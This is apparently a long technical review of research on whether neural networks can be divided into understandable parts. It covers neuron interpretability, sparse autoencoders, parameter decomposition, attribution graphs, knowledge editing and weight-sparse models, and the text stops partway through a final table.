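| Opacity is inevitable | As models become more capable, people need no more reading to explain a typical answer correctly |
| Mechanisms are the wrong level | Explanations based on mechanisms predict a model's behaviour in rare cases better than high-level patterns do |
| People can read the structure piece by piece | Explanations of single parts keep failing when activity elsewhere in the network changes |
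| A separate, readable model is better | With the same data, readable models fall further behind networks as the subject becomes broader |

A failure to find separate parts is, by itself, weak evidence that a network has none, because the method may be at fault, as it was with the microprocessor. Researchers could reduce this doubt by first testing the method on networks built to have separate parts. If it reliably found those parts but found nothing similar in an ordinary network of the same size, that would be much better evidence that the ordinary network can't be understood piece by piece.

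## Measurements of separable parts in trained networks

Researchers who look for parts in a trained network have to choose how to divide it. They can treat each neuron as a part, treat each direction (a fixed combination of many neurons' activity) as a part, or divide the weights. A network that looks tangled under one division may look orderly under another.

Two neurons are enough to show this. Suppose that a network keeps track of two facts about a sentence, its tense (a) and its politeness (b), and that its neurons have the activity

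n₁ = a + b, n₂ = a − b.

Both neurons respond to both facts, so switching off either neuron corrupts both facts. But half the sum of the two activities is a, and half the difference is b. A researcher who works with these two directions can erase the tense without changing the politeness.

In most language models, layers of neurons alternate with attention layers. A neuron calculates one number, its activation, from the output of earlier layers. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. Researchers can therefore study what activates a neuron separately from what it contributes, and the two can differ.

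### Neurons

Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought that neurons were the wrong units for dividing a network into parts. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present with strength 1, measuring the neurons' activity along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and later layers can ignore the negative results. The results become less reliable when several concepts occur together. If networks work like this, each neuron responds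 to a nearly arbitrary set of things, and nobody can understand a network by examining one neuron at a time.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata had helped find some of the original evidence for it. In 2023, raters scoring the neurons of a small language model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

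Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. This is good evidence against superposition as the reason the original neurons were hard to interpret, because the new version had no more neurons. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's view that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detected a V shape common to both.

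For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, often with minor related ones, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent could not yet be interpreted. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because negative values can also carry a signal in most current models. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) points out that many earlier studies assumed that only positive values do, which is true of an older design that sets negative values to zero. But a neuron whose poles each have one job can still have two unrelated jobs.

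The figures also depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they accept as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and considers it much less worrying than arbitrary mixing. Knowing the history makes the neuron understandable, but it also lets people connect things that looked unrelated beforehand, and with enough imagination they can find something in common between almost any two things. A stricter test is whether a short description of a neuron predicts its behaviour on new text.

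### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that has most of its neurons in groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. Another model then used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

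That accuracy is less impressive for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge misclassifies about 5 per cent of both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly, but also about 5,000 others. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off and then substituted activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the descriptions. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the procedure could possibly have repaired. It worked for strong activations, but the descriptions are less informative about weak ones.

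Weak activations seem to matter little on average. For each token, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They removed no activations from the "shared expert", a group of neurons that every token passes through.

A pseudonymous account on LessWrong repeated the measurement on 23 public models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed each model the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counted how many neurons it needed for each token:

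| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 per cent of its neurons, and the smallest needed 37.9 per cent. In Goodfire's model, the share was 12 per cent after inneratom-ai included the shared expert and ranked all the neurons together.

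These counts are the closest thing so far to a measurement of how much someone would have to read to explain one step of a model's output. They grow with the model, which gives some support to the view that opacity is inevitable. But they grow more slowly than the models do. The largest Gemma 3 has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest and needs 20 times as many neurons. The same percentage is also a stricter limit for larger models, because their loss is lower to begin with. Someone who only wants to know why a model wrote "Paris" instead of "Rome" may be able to ignore most of the 286,000 neurons, because many of them probably help both words equally.

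### What neurons contribute

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), examined what each neuron adds to the running total, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Someone who looked only at the inputs would miss this and think the neuron polysemantic.

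In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This result is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron that adds one concept at a time can still have several uses. A neuron's output also had roughly the same meaning in most layers, so someone who learns to read it in one layer doesn't have to start again in the next.

Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread out. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. A single fact therefore can't be removed without affecting others, but a person can understand each of the parts that support it.

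In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers chose neurons by reading descriptions and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So the descriptions capture enough of what neurons do to be useful, but for detection they miss something that training finds.

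### How much of a model the neuron studies cover

Attention layers contain no neurons of this kind, so the studies leave out what those layers do. According to the summary in *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. According to the same summary, Chris Potts, who had defended interpretability against sceptics the year before, thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch.

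Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent don't contradict each other, because a description of one neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them combine. I take the neuron results as fairly strong evidence that neurons are better parts than researchers thought in 2023, but as much weaker evidence that anyone understands what the parts do together.

Another reply is that a small average rise in loss on ordinary text could hide a large change in situations nobody has seen yet, and that a neuron's weak activations might matter only in those situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations.

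### Directions and three kinds of modularity

If neurons are not the right parts, some combination of them might be. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three kinds of modularity for a pair of functions, A and B. They take the list h of a layer's activations and transform it into a new list,

z = Qh,

whose entries fall into three blocks, for A, for B, and for everything else. The kinds of modularity differ in what Q may do:

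- Unit-level: Q may only reorder the neurons, so each function needs its own neurons.
- Orthogonal: Q may rotate the activity, so each function needs its own directions, at right angles to those of the other.
- Linear: Q may be any reversible linear transformation that doesn't distort the activity too much, so the directions need not be at right angles.

Reordering is a special case of rotation, which is a special case of a reversible linear transformation, so a network that is modular in the first sense is also modular in the other two. The network that stores tense and politeness as a + b and a − b is modular only after a rotation. If its neurons held a + b and b instead, the directions for a and b would be 45 degrees apart, so separating them fully would require a more general reversible linear transformation.

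Saha and colleagues tested this on small recurrent networks, which process their input over many time steps, trained on 11 tasks from psychology experiments. In one task the network had to respond in the opposite direction to a signal, and in another it had to report which of two signals was stronger. For each kind of modularity, they looked for a block of z for each task, set that block to zero at every time step, and transformed the result back into activations. A successful division damages one task and spares the other, whichever block they switch off. Their score counts the intended damage and takes the damage to the other task into account:

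| Kind of modularity | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two types of network differ in the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. Softplus activations are never negative, while tanh activations range from −1 to 1. Earlier researchers had concluded that the tanh networks were not modular, because few of their neurons specialised in one task. A program that searched for better groupings of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. Rotating the activity revealed parts that no grouping of neurons had shown.

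The tanh result is good evidence that mixed neurons don't make a network inseparable, but the scores are still well short of a clean separation. The search for directions also isn't perfect. It gave the softplus networks slightly lower scores for linear modularity than for orthogonal modularity, even though every rotation is an allowed linear transformation.

For image and language models trained by others, Saha and colleagues used a weaker test. They looked for one set of directions for an image's content and another for its artistic style, or one for a sentence's meaning and another for its grammar. They then checked whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence along each set of directions shared the property that set was meant to capture. In the image test, each picture had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The two kinds of information were separable,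 but this test doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses them separately, though switching them off might.

Both tests also start from functions the researchers named in advance. They separate two chosen functions and leave the remaining block unexplained, so someone who doesn't yet know what a network is doing needs a method for finding candidate parts. The tests on image and language models usually covered only the layer before the output.

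### Sparse autoencoders

The usual method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder calculates

f = max(0, Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c,

where f contains the strengths of the features, each column of D is one feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. In a common version, training minimises |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the total of the strengths in f. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. The dictionary can have many more features than the layer has neurons, so the method can recover overlapping directions.

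A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so its features replace the layer's calculation as well as its activity. Researchers then try to label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that running a language model on reconstructions from one of the best autoencoders of the time reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4 reduced the model to about the level it had reached after a tenth of its training. The features could leave out the behaviour that a safety researcher is looking for.

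Feature labels also need care, because a feature that fires on a recognisable kind of text may partly reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks whose weights were still random, and the usual overall scores often couldn't distinguish these autoencoders from ones for trained networks. Sparse autoencoders may not even be necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the autoencoders' features do.

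### Do features split, nest or cluster?

Features tend to split as the dictionary grows. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a code for sending files as text. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. The following year, Adly Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary with 1 million features had one for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had 11.

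Splitting might show finer detail, but it can also be an artefact. In the extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every example in its training data and reconstruct them all without revealing any general rule. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features on a small language model. Nearly all the features were in use at both sizes, and the researchers confirmed that the larger dictionaries were splitting old features more than finding new ones. The splitting had no obvious stopping point, though an eightfold increase in dictionary size can't show that it never ends.

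The larger dictionaries can still lack features for things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough of London, but Templeton's group found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

The split features suggest a hierarchy, with San Francisco above its districts, but the levels are unreliable. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a problem they called feature absorption. A dictionary might have a feature for words that begin with "s" and a narrower one for the word "short". The penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, so training can build the initial letter into the narrower feature, and the general feature then does not activate on "short". Someone who reads the general feature's label will wrongly think that it covers all words that begin with "s", and can't tell from the label which words are exceptions.

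Features can also have several parents, as Wikipedia's categories do. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke the feature for Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and fame. Leask's group concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a single correct set of units, because one autoencoder's features can be combinations of another's.

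Some evidence suggests that features form larger regions. In 2024, Yuxiao Li, Max Tegmark and colleagues grouped the features of a model with about 2 billion parameters by whether they fired in the same stretches of text. Features that fired together tended to have similar directions, and those for mathematics and computer code formed a separate region. This resembles the communities in Wikipedia's links. But features may fire together only because the same documents contain both subjects, and that would not make the region a module.

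### Dividing the weights

Features describe a network's activity, but the weights do the calculating. Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights into parameter components, pieces that add up to the original weights and are each meant to carry out one mechanism. They ask the pieces to meet four conditions:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- As few as possible are needed for any one input.
- Any of the others can be switched off, in any combination, without changing the output.
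- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the last condition, the whole network could count as a single component. Without the third, a researcher could invent a component for each training example, make it reproduce the right answer, and call the other components unnecessary for that example. The components would then list the right answers without describing how the network produces them.

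The third condition also covers parts that hide each other's effects. Suppose one part adds 3 points to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Switching off both changes nothing, so under a weaker test both might count as irrelevant. Switching off only one changes the score, so under this condition both count as necessary. It also covers some cases of self-repair, because switching off a part together with its backup exposes the effect.

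A component the size of the whole network would take up as much memory as the network, and ten thousand of them would take up ten thousand times as much. The group therefore works with smaller pieces called subcomponents, each consisting of two lists of numbers, V and U. For an input x, the calculation that a table of weights W performs becomes

Wx ≈ (V₁·x)U₁ + (V₂·x)U₂ + …

Each subcomponent checks how strongly the input points in the direction V, and adds that much of U to the output. The method then has these steps:

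1. It sets up more subcomponents than each table of weights has rows or columns, with a remainder that makes the sum exact.
2. A second network looks at the first one's activity and estimates, for every token, how necessary each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1.
3. The program wholly or partly switches off the unnecessary ones. It tries random combinations and also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.
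4. It compares the resulting predictions with the original ones. It then adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the difference, while marking as few subcomponents as possible as necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert between tokens and activity. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. Processing a token required 205 of them on average.

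| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones switched partly off at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the typical probability the model gives to the right token falls from about 6.7 to 5.3 per cent. The original model had passed a loss of 2.94 after only 12 per cent of its training, so the explanation is missing much of what the model learned in the other 88 per cent.

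The worst combinations are far more damaging. The group measured how much the predictions diverged from the original ones, with 0 meaning no difference. A search for harmful combinations, which could change only subcomponents marked as unnecessary, produced a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability could score no higher than 10.8. The third condition, meant to ensure that the rest of the network can be ignored, therefore holds for most combinations people would try but fails badly for some. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since a long enough search can add up tiny effects from thousands of irrelevant pieces, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

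### The size of the explanation

A rough calculation from their figures shows that the complete description may be as long as the network, but the part that bears on one prediction is much shorter. A subcomponent has 1,536 numbers in an attention layer and 3,840 in a layer of neurons, so the 10,000 in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the weights they describe. The 205 that matter for an average token contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million, equal to 1 to 3 per cent of the number in those weights.

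Finding the subcomponents takes more computing resources than storing them. The starting set has two to five times as many numbers as the weights, and the program has to run the model repeatedly with different combinations of subcomponents switched off while training a second network. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 15,000 times larger than this one. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model for only some kinds of text, which would take less computation but would leave out parts that matter only for other kinds.

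Unlike the transcoders' features, the subcomponents did not keep splitting. When the group supplied from half to four times the original number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). This is the best evidence so far that a method can find a number of parts that depends on the network rather than on the size of the dictionary. However, it comes from small models, including artificial ones whose mechanisms the researchers knew.

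### What the subcomponents do

To test whether the subcomponents made sense, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts for which the trained network used the same subcomponent and one for which it didn't, then asked the model to find the odd one out. When the researchers ignored low importance values, the model did about as well as it did with standard transcoders. Sometimes a subcomponent seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether its input was positive or negative, much like the poles of a neuron.

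A few subcomponents have clear roles. In the model's second layer, one is active for forms of the verb "to be". It interacts with one that is active for the word "it" and another that is active for words such as "there" that tend to come before the verb. Together they help the model handle phrases like "there is" and "it is".

How researchers divide an attention layer into parts affects what they find. They usually study one head at a time, and one model has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. But the subcomponents behind this behaviour extend across several heads, so someone who studied only the most obvious head would have mistaken part of the mechanism for the whole. When researchers removed the interaction between one pair of subcomponents, attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate.

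The group has traced only a handful of behaviours in this way, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". Researchers know roughly when most of the 10,000 subcomponents are necessary, but not how they work together.

### Dividing a classifier by its answers

Some researchers start from what a network does as a whole. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026), Lee, Seong and colleagues define decomposability for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into classes. They divide a classifier into smaller networks that each score certain classes, then combine the scores into an answer.

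The smaller networks' combined answers must match the original network's on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the answer. Overall accuracy can hide errors there. If 5 per cent of inputs are borderline and dividing the network changes the answer to a fifth of them, only 1 per cent of all answers change. The smaller networks must also differ enough from one another, and each must be noticeably smaller than the original, because otherwise several copies of the whole network would pass the test.

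Transformers that classified text largely passed this test, while image classifiers often failed. Some of the image classifiers were also Transformers, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the basic design. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks may be inherently hard to divide. Alternatively, their method of removing parts may work less well on images.

The result covers a classifier's answers but not the far more varied behaviour of a chatbot. Even when the test succeeds, a person may be unable to explain what any of the smaller networks does. The smaller networks are still useful, because a program can check their properties more easily than those of a large network.

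### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show how parts work together on a single prompt. Its points are the active features or subcomponents, and its arrows show how strongly each one influences others and the final answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features from a type of transcoder to make such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

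That intervention is better evidence than a label because it shows that the model uses the features as the graph depicts. But the group reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts and judged the explanations themselves, so a quarter is not an estimate of how often the graphs would give insight in everyday use.

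A graph also omits part of the explanation. If features for "Texas" and "capital" both point to "Austin", the arrows alone don't show whether the model needs both or whether either would be enough. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same limitation in the graphs they made from subcomponents, which show where information flows but can't be used to calculate the model's output without the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team had the long-term aim of understanding networks fully by breaking them into components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting unwanted behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down,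 which makes it more urgent to have some way of looking inside them, even an incomplete one.

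## Editing knowledge in networks and training networks to be modular

Researchers can also test whether a network stores its knowledge in separate modules by correcting a single fact. If it did, everything that follows from that fact would change too, and the rest would stay the same. Ordinary language models pass this test only in part, so some researchers build networks with parts that are separate from the start.

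### Changing one fact

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the leading editing methods. Suppose an editor wants a model to answer that gelato comes from Portugal. When the model processes the word "gelato", the neurons in an early layer produce a list of activations, called the key, k. A table of weights W turns the key into an output, Wk, which later layers use. Editing then takes four steps:

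1. A program finds a different output, v, that would make the model answer "Portugal".
2. It runs the model on a large sample of other text and records the keys that occur.
3. It works out which changes to W would leave the outputs for those keys as they are.
4. From these it chooses a change, Δ, for which (W + Δ)k is close to v.

For example, suppose each key has three numbers and the output is a single number. Two facts that should stay the same have the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and gelato has the key (1, 0, 1). Adding 3 to the third weight raises the output for gelato by 3 and doesn't affect the other two facts.

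A fact with the key (0, 1, 1) would also change if the sample had missed it. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the protection is only approximate because any sample is finite. The number of possible edits is also limited. Once the editor protects the new fact about gelato along with the other two, any change to the three weights alters at least one of these facts. Real layers have thousands of weights per output, so they allow many more edits before this happens.

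### What follows from an edit

Until 2023, most tests of editing checked only that the model gave the new answer and that unrelated answers stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) also tested whether the model answered related questions consistently with the edit. For example, after an editor adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince, the model should answer that Prince is Carminowe's sibling. It should also name Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince), and it should still give the right name for Prince's mother.

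The study tested three editing methods on GPT-2, which was already a small model at the time, and counted only edits that had worked and questions about facts the model had known beforehand. The edited models got 27 to 39 per cent of the logical consequences right, and 14 to 39 per cent of the questions that combined the new fact with another one. They correctly answered only 34 to 39 per cent of the questions about the same subject whose answers the edit should not have changed.

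Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". With the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher on average than ROME, one of the three editing methods. Since the model could often work out what followed from a fact in its prompt, much of the difficulty must have come from the way ROME changed the weights.

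Later methods improved unevenly. *SUIT* (2025) made 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. Models edited with AlphaEdit got 21 per cent of the logical consequences right and 48 per cent of the questions that combined the new fact with something already known about its object. The paper's own method scored 26 and 50 per cent.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model trained on a new fact may not use it to answer related questions. To name the capital of the country that gelato comes from, a model has to identify the country and then find its capital. The second step uses the model's internal representation of the country, beginning in the early or middle layers. Fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on sentences stating that gelato comes from Portugal trains it to output "Portugal" but leaves that representation about as far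 from Portugal as before. One fine-tuned model still answered "Rome" when asked for the capital.

The representation of the country is the interface between the two steps. Shi replaced only this representation, using the one that the original model produces for the new country (or person, in other questions). In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of correct answers from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent for each of several editing methods. I think this is good evidence that the step from a country to its capital is a module, because it often still works when the country is replaced.

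Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce the right representation. Let h be the model's activations at the end of the phrase "the country of origin of gelato", and e the original model's activations for "Portugal" in the sentence "This is about Portugal". LEGIBLE adds to ordinary fine-tuning the penalty

|h − e|² / |e|²,

which is zero when the two match. It also adds a penalty for changing the representations for three other subjects, such as the country of origin of some other food. After this training, the model answered "Lisbon".

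Shi compared several methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 213 questions of this kind:

| Method | Consequences correct | Same kind of fact about other subjects, still correct | Unrelated facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 26–42% | 65–83% |
| CaKE (fine-tuning with added reasoning exercises) | 27–34% | 25–39% | 71–82% |
| AlphaEdit | 46–53% | 93–99% | 92–99% |
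| LEGIBLE | 62–71% | 46–66% | 79–92% |

No method does well on every measure. LEGIBLE gets the most consequences of an edit right, but it spoils a third to a half of the similar facts about other subjects, while AlphaEdit spoils almost none. Before editing, the models combined their own facts correctly in only 51 to 54 per cent of cases, so a perfect score would be too much to expect. A model with 14 billion parameters got 78 per cent of the consequences right with LEGIBLE. Shi made one edit at a time and didn't let the models write out their reasoning, which might have helped.

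AlphaEdit also usually fails when a question describes the subject of an edited fact without naming it, because it stores the fact under the subject's name. For example, after changing the capital of Italy, an editor might ask for the capital of the country where pizza originated. Models edited with AlphaEdit answered only 2 to 12 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 73 to 94 per cent for LEGIBLE.

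### After thousands of edits

Studies disagree about whether correcting a few thousand facts in a language model damages the rest of the model. According to *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), AlphaEdit and three other editing methods reduced a model's scores on general language tests to almost zero within about 4,000 edits. But *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) tested AlphaEdit with up to 10,000 edits and found a gradual decline, starting at around 5,000, and no collapse.

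*Moir* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences. AlphaEdit was stable on two families of models, OLMo2 and Llama 3. On Qwen3, scores in mathematics and programming fell to almost zero when AlphaEdit used a sample of Wikipedia text to work out what to protect, but stayed close to normal with a different sample. Wikipedia contains little computer code, so the keys that matter for programming may have been unprotected, like the key (0, 1, 1) in the small example.

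Newer methods can make more edits before the model breaks down. *Norm Anchors* describes one that kept a model working through 20,877 edits, although one test score fell noticeably. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports making 10,000 edits without ruining the model, partly because the method protects earlier edits from later ones. A model edited with *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, still gave good answers after 20,000 edits. In one of that paper's comparisons, a model edited with AlphaEdit answered a question about a river crossing with "Carrick Roads is" and then repeated "Carr" many times.

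These results show that people can make many local changes to a network without destroying it. They are weaker evidence that the network is made of modules, because a program has to search for a harmless change each time, and the original network didn't have a boundary around each fact.

### Extracting one skill

If skills were modules, someone could also take one out of a large network and discard the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this in *On the creation of narrow AI* because a model that can only write code, for example, might be cheaper and safer than a general-purpose one.

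They began by training small networks to compute parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Four simple tasks each used a group of four bits, and a harder task used all 16 bits together. When the training data included all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the harder one within two billion examples, and most of these needed fewer than 200 million. When the data included only the harder task, none of the 40 learned it. The successful networks probably computed the parity of each group and then combined the four results. A network may therefore have to learn a broad range of skills before it can learn a particular narrow one.

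Michaud and colleagues then trained networks on two separate families of tasks and tried to keep only their ability to do one. They removed the neurons that mattered least to that family and briefly retrained the networks on it. Even when they removed as many neurons as they could, the networks often kept some ability on the other family. How entangled the two abilities were depended on the random starting weights, so tasks with nothing in common can still end up sharing neurons by chance.

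Further training with a penalty on each neuron's weights solved this problem in the small networks. The penalty pushes all of an unneeded neuron's weights towards zero together. Afterwards, the researchers could remove more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and they could not recover the other skill.

Michaud and colleagues tried to cut down a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, so that it kept only the ability to predict Python code. Removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python, once the model had been retrained a moderate amount. This suggests that the skill is spread over many neurons, but retraining may also have repaired the damage from the removals. For a given amount of data, cutting down the existing model still gave a better small Python model than training a new one. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else the smaller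 model could do, so the experiment doesn't show that they had separated Python from the model's other skills.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to prevent the tangle during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

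They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else in the model frozen at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit instead, the model did much worse, so the circuit was also necessary.

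The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to where the text has to close. These components have only 41 connections, including the nine in the circuit, so each has a short interface.

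Gao and colleagues put another explanation to a harder test by using it to predict a mistake. One model tracked whether a list was inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. According to this explanation, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected mistake is much better evidence for an explanation than a plausible label is. But this circuit was harder to isolate, and the researchers doubted that they could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

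Keeping fewer weights in a network of a given size makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A wider network improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their models also took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of equal ability. They expect such networks will probably never match the best models.

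They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other kind. This method could eventually make ordinary models easier to understand, but so far they have tried it only on very simple behaviour.

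*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people can explain a substantial share of a sparse network's remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of the weights in an ordinary network.

### Memories that a model looks up

Designers can move part of a model's knowledge into a separate store instead of untangling everything. At Apple, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues did this for facts that rarely come up, in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025). A program divided 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by similarity, then kept dividing each group into 16 smaller ones until there were four levels. In the main experiments, each group had its own block of weights, except the smallest groups, at the fourth level. During training, each document changed the shared model and the blocks for the groups it belonged to, but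 no other blocks.

To answer a question, the program compares it with the centres of 16 groups at each of four levels, so it finds the right group at every level in 64 comparisons. This works like the labelled warehouse, except that the labels are numbers and a program created them. Because each group contains similar documents, training on other subjects is less likely to overwrite a rare fact.

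Pouransari and colleagues compared the blocks chosen for each question with a general-purpose block of the same size, which the same model used for every question. These are average scores on seven tests of specific knowledge:

| Shared model | All blocks together | Blocks loaded per question | With general block | With chosen blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 4.6 billion | 18 million | 35.7% | 40.3% |
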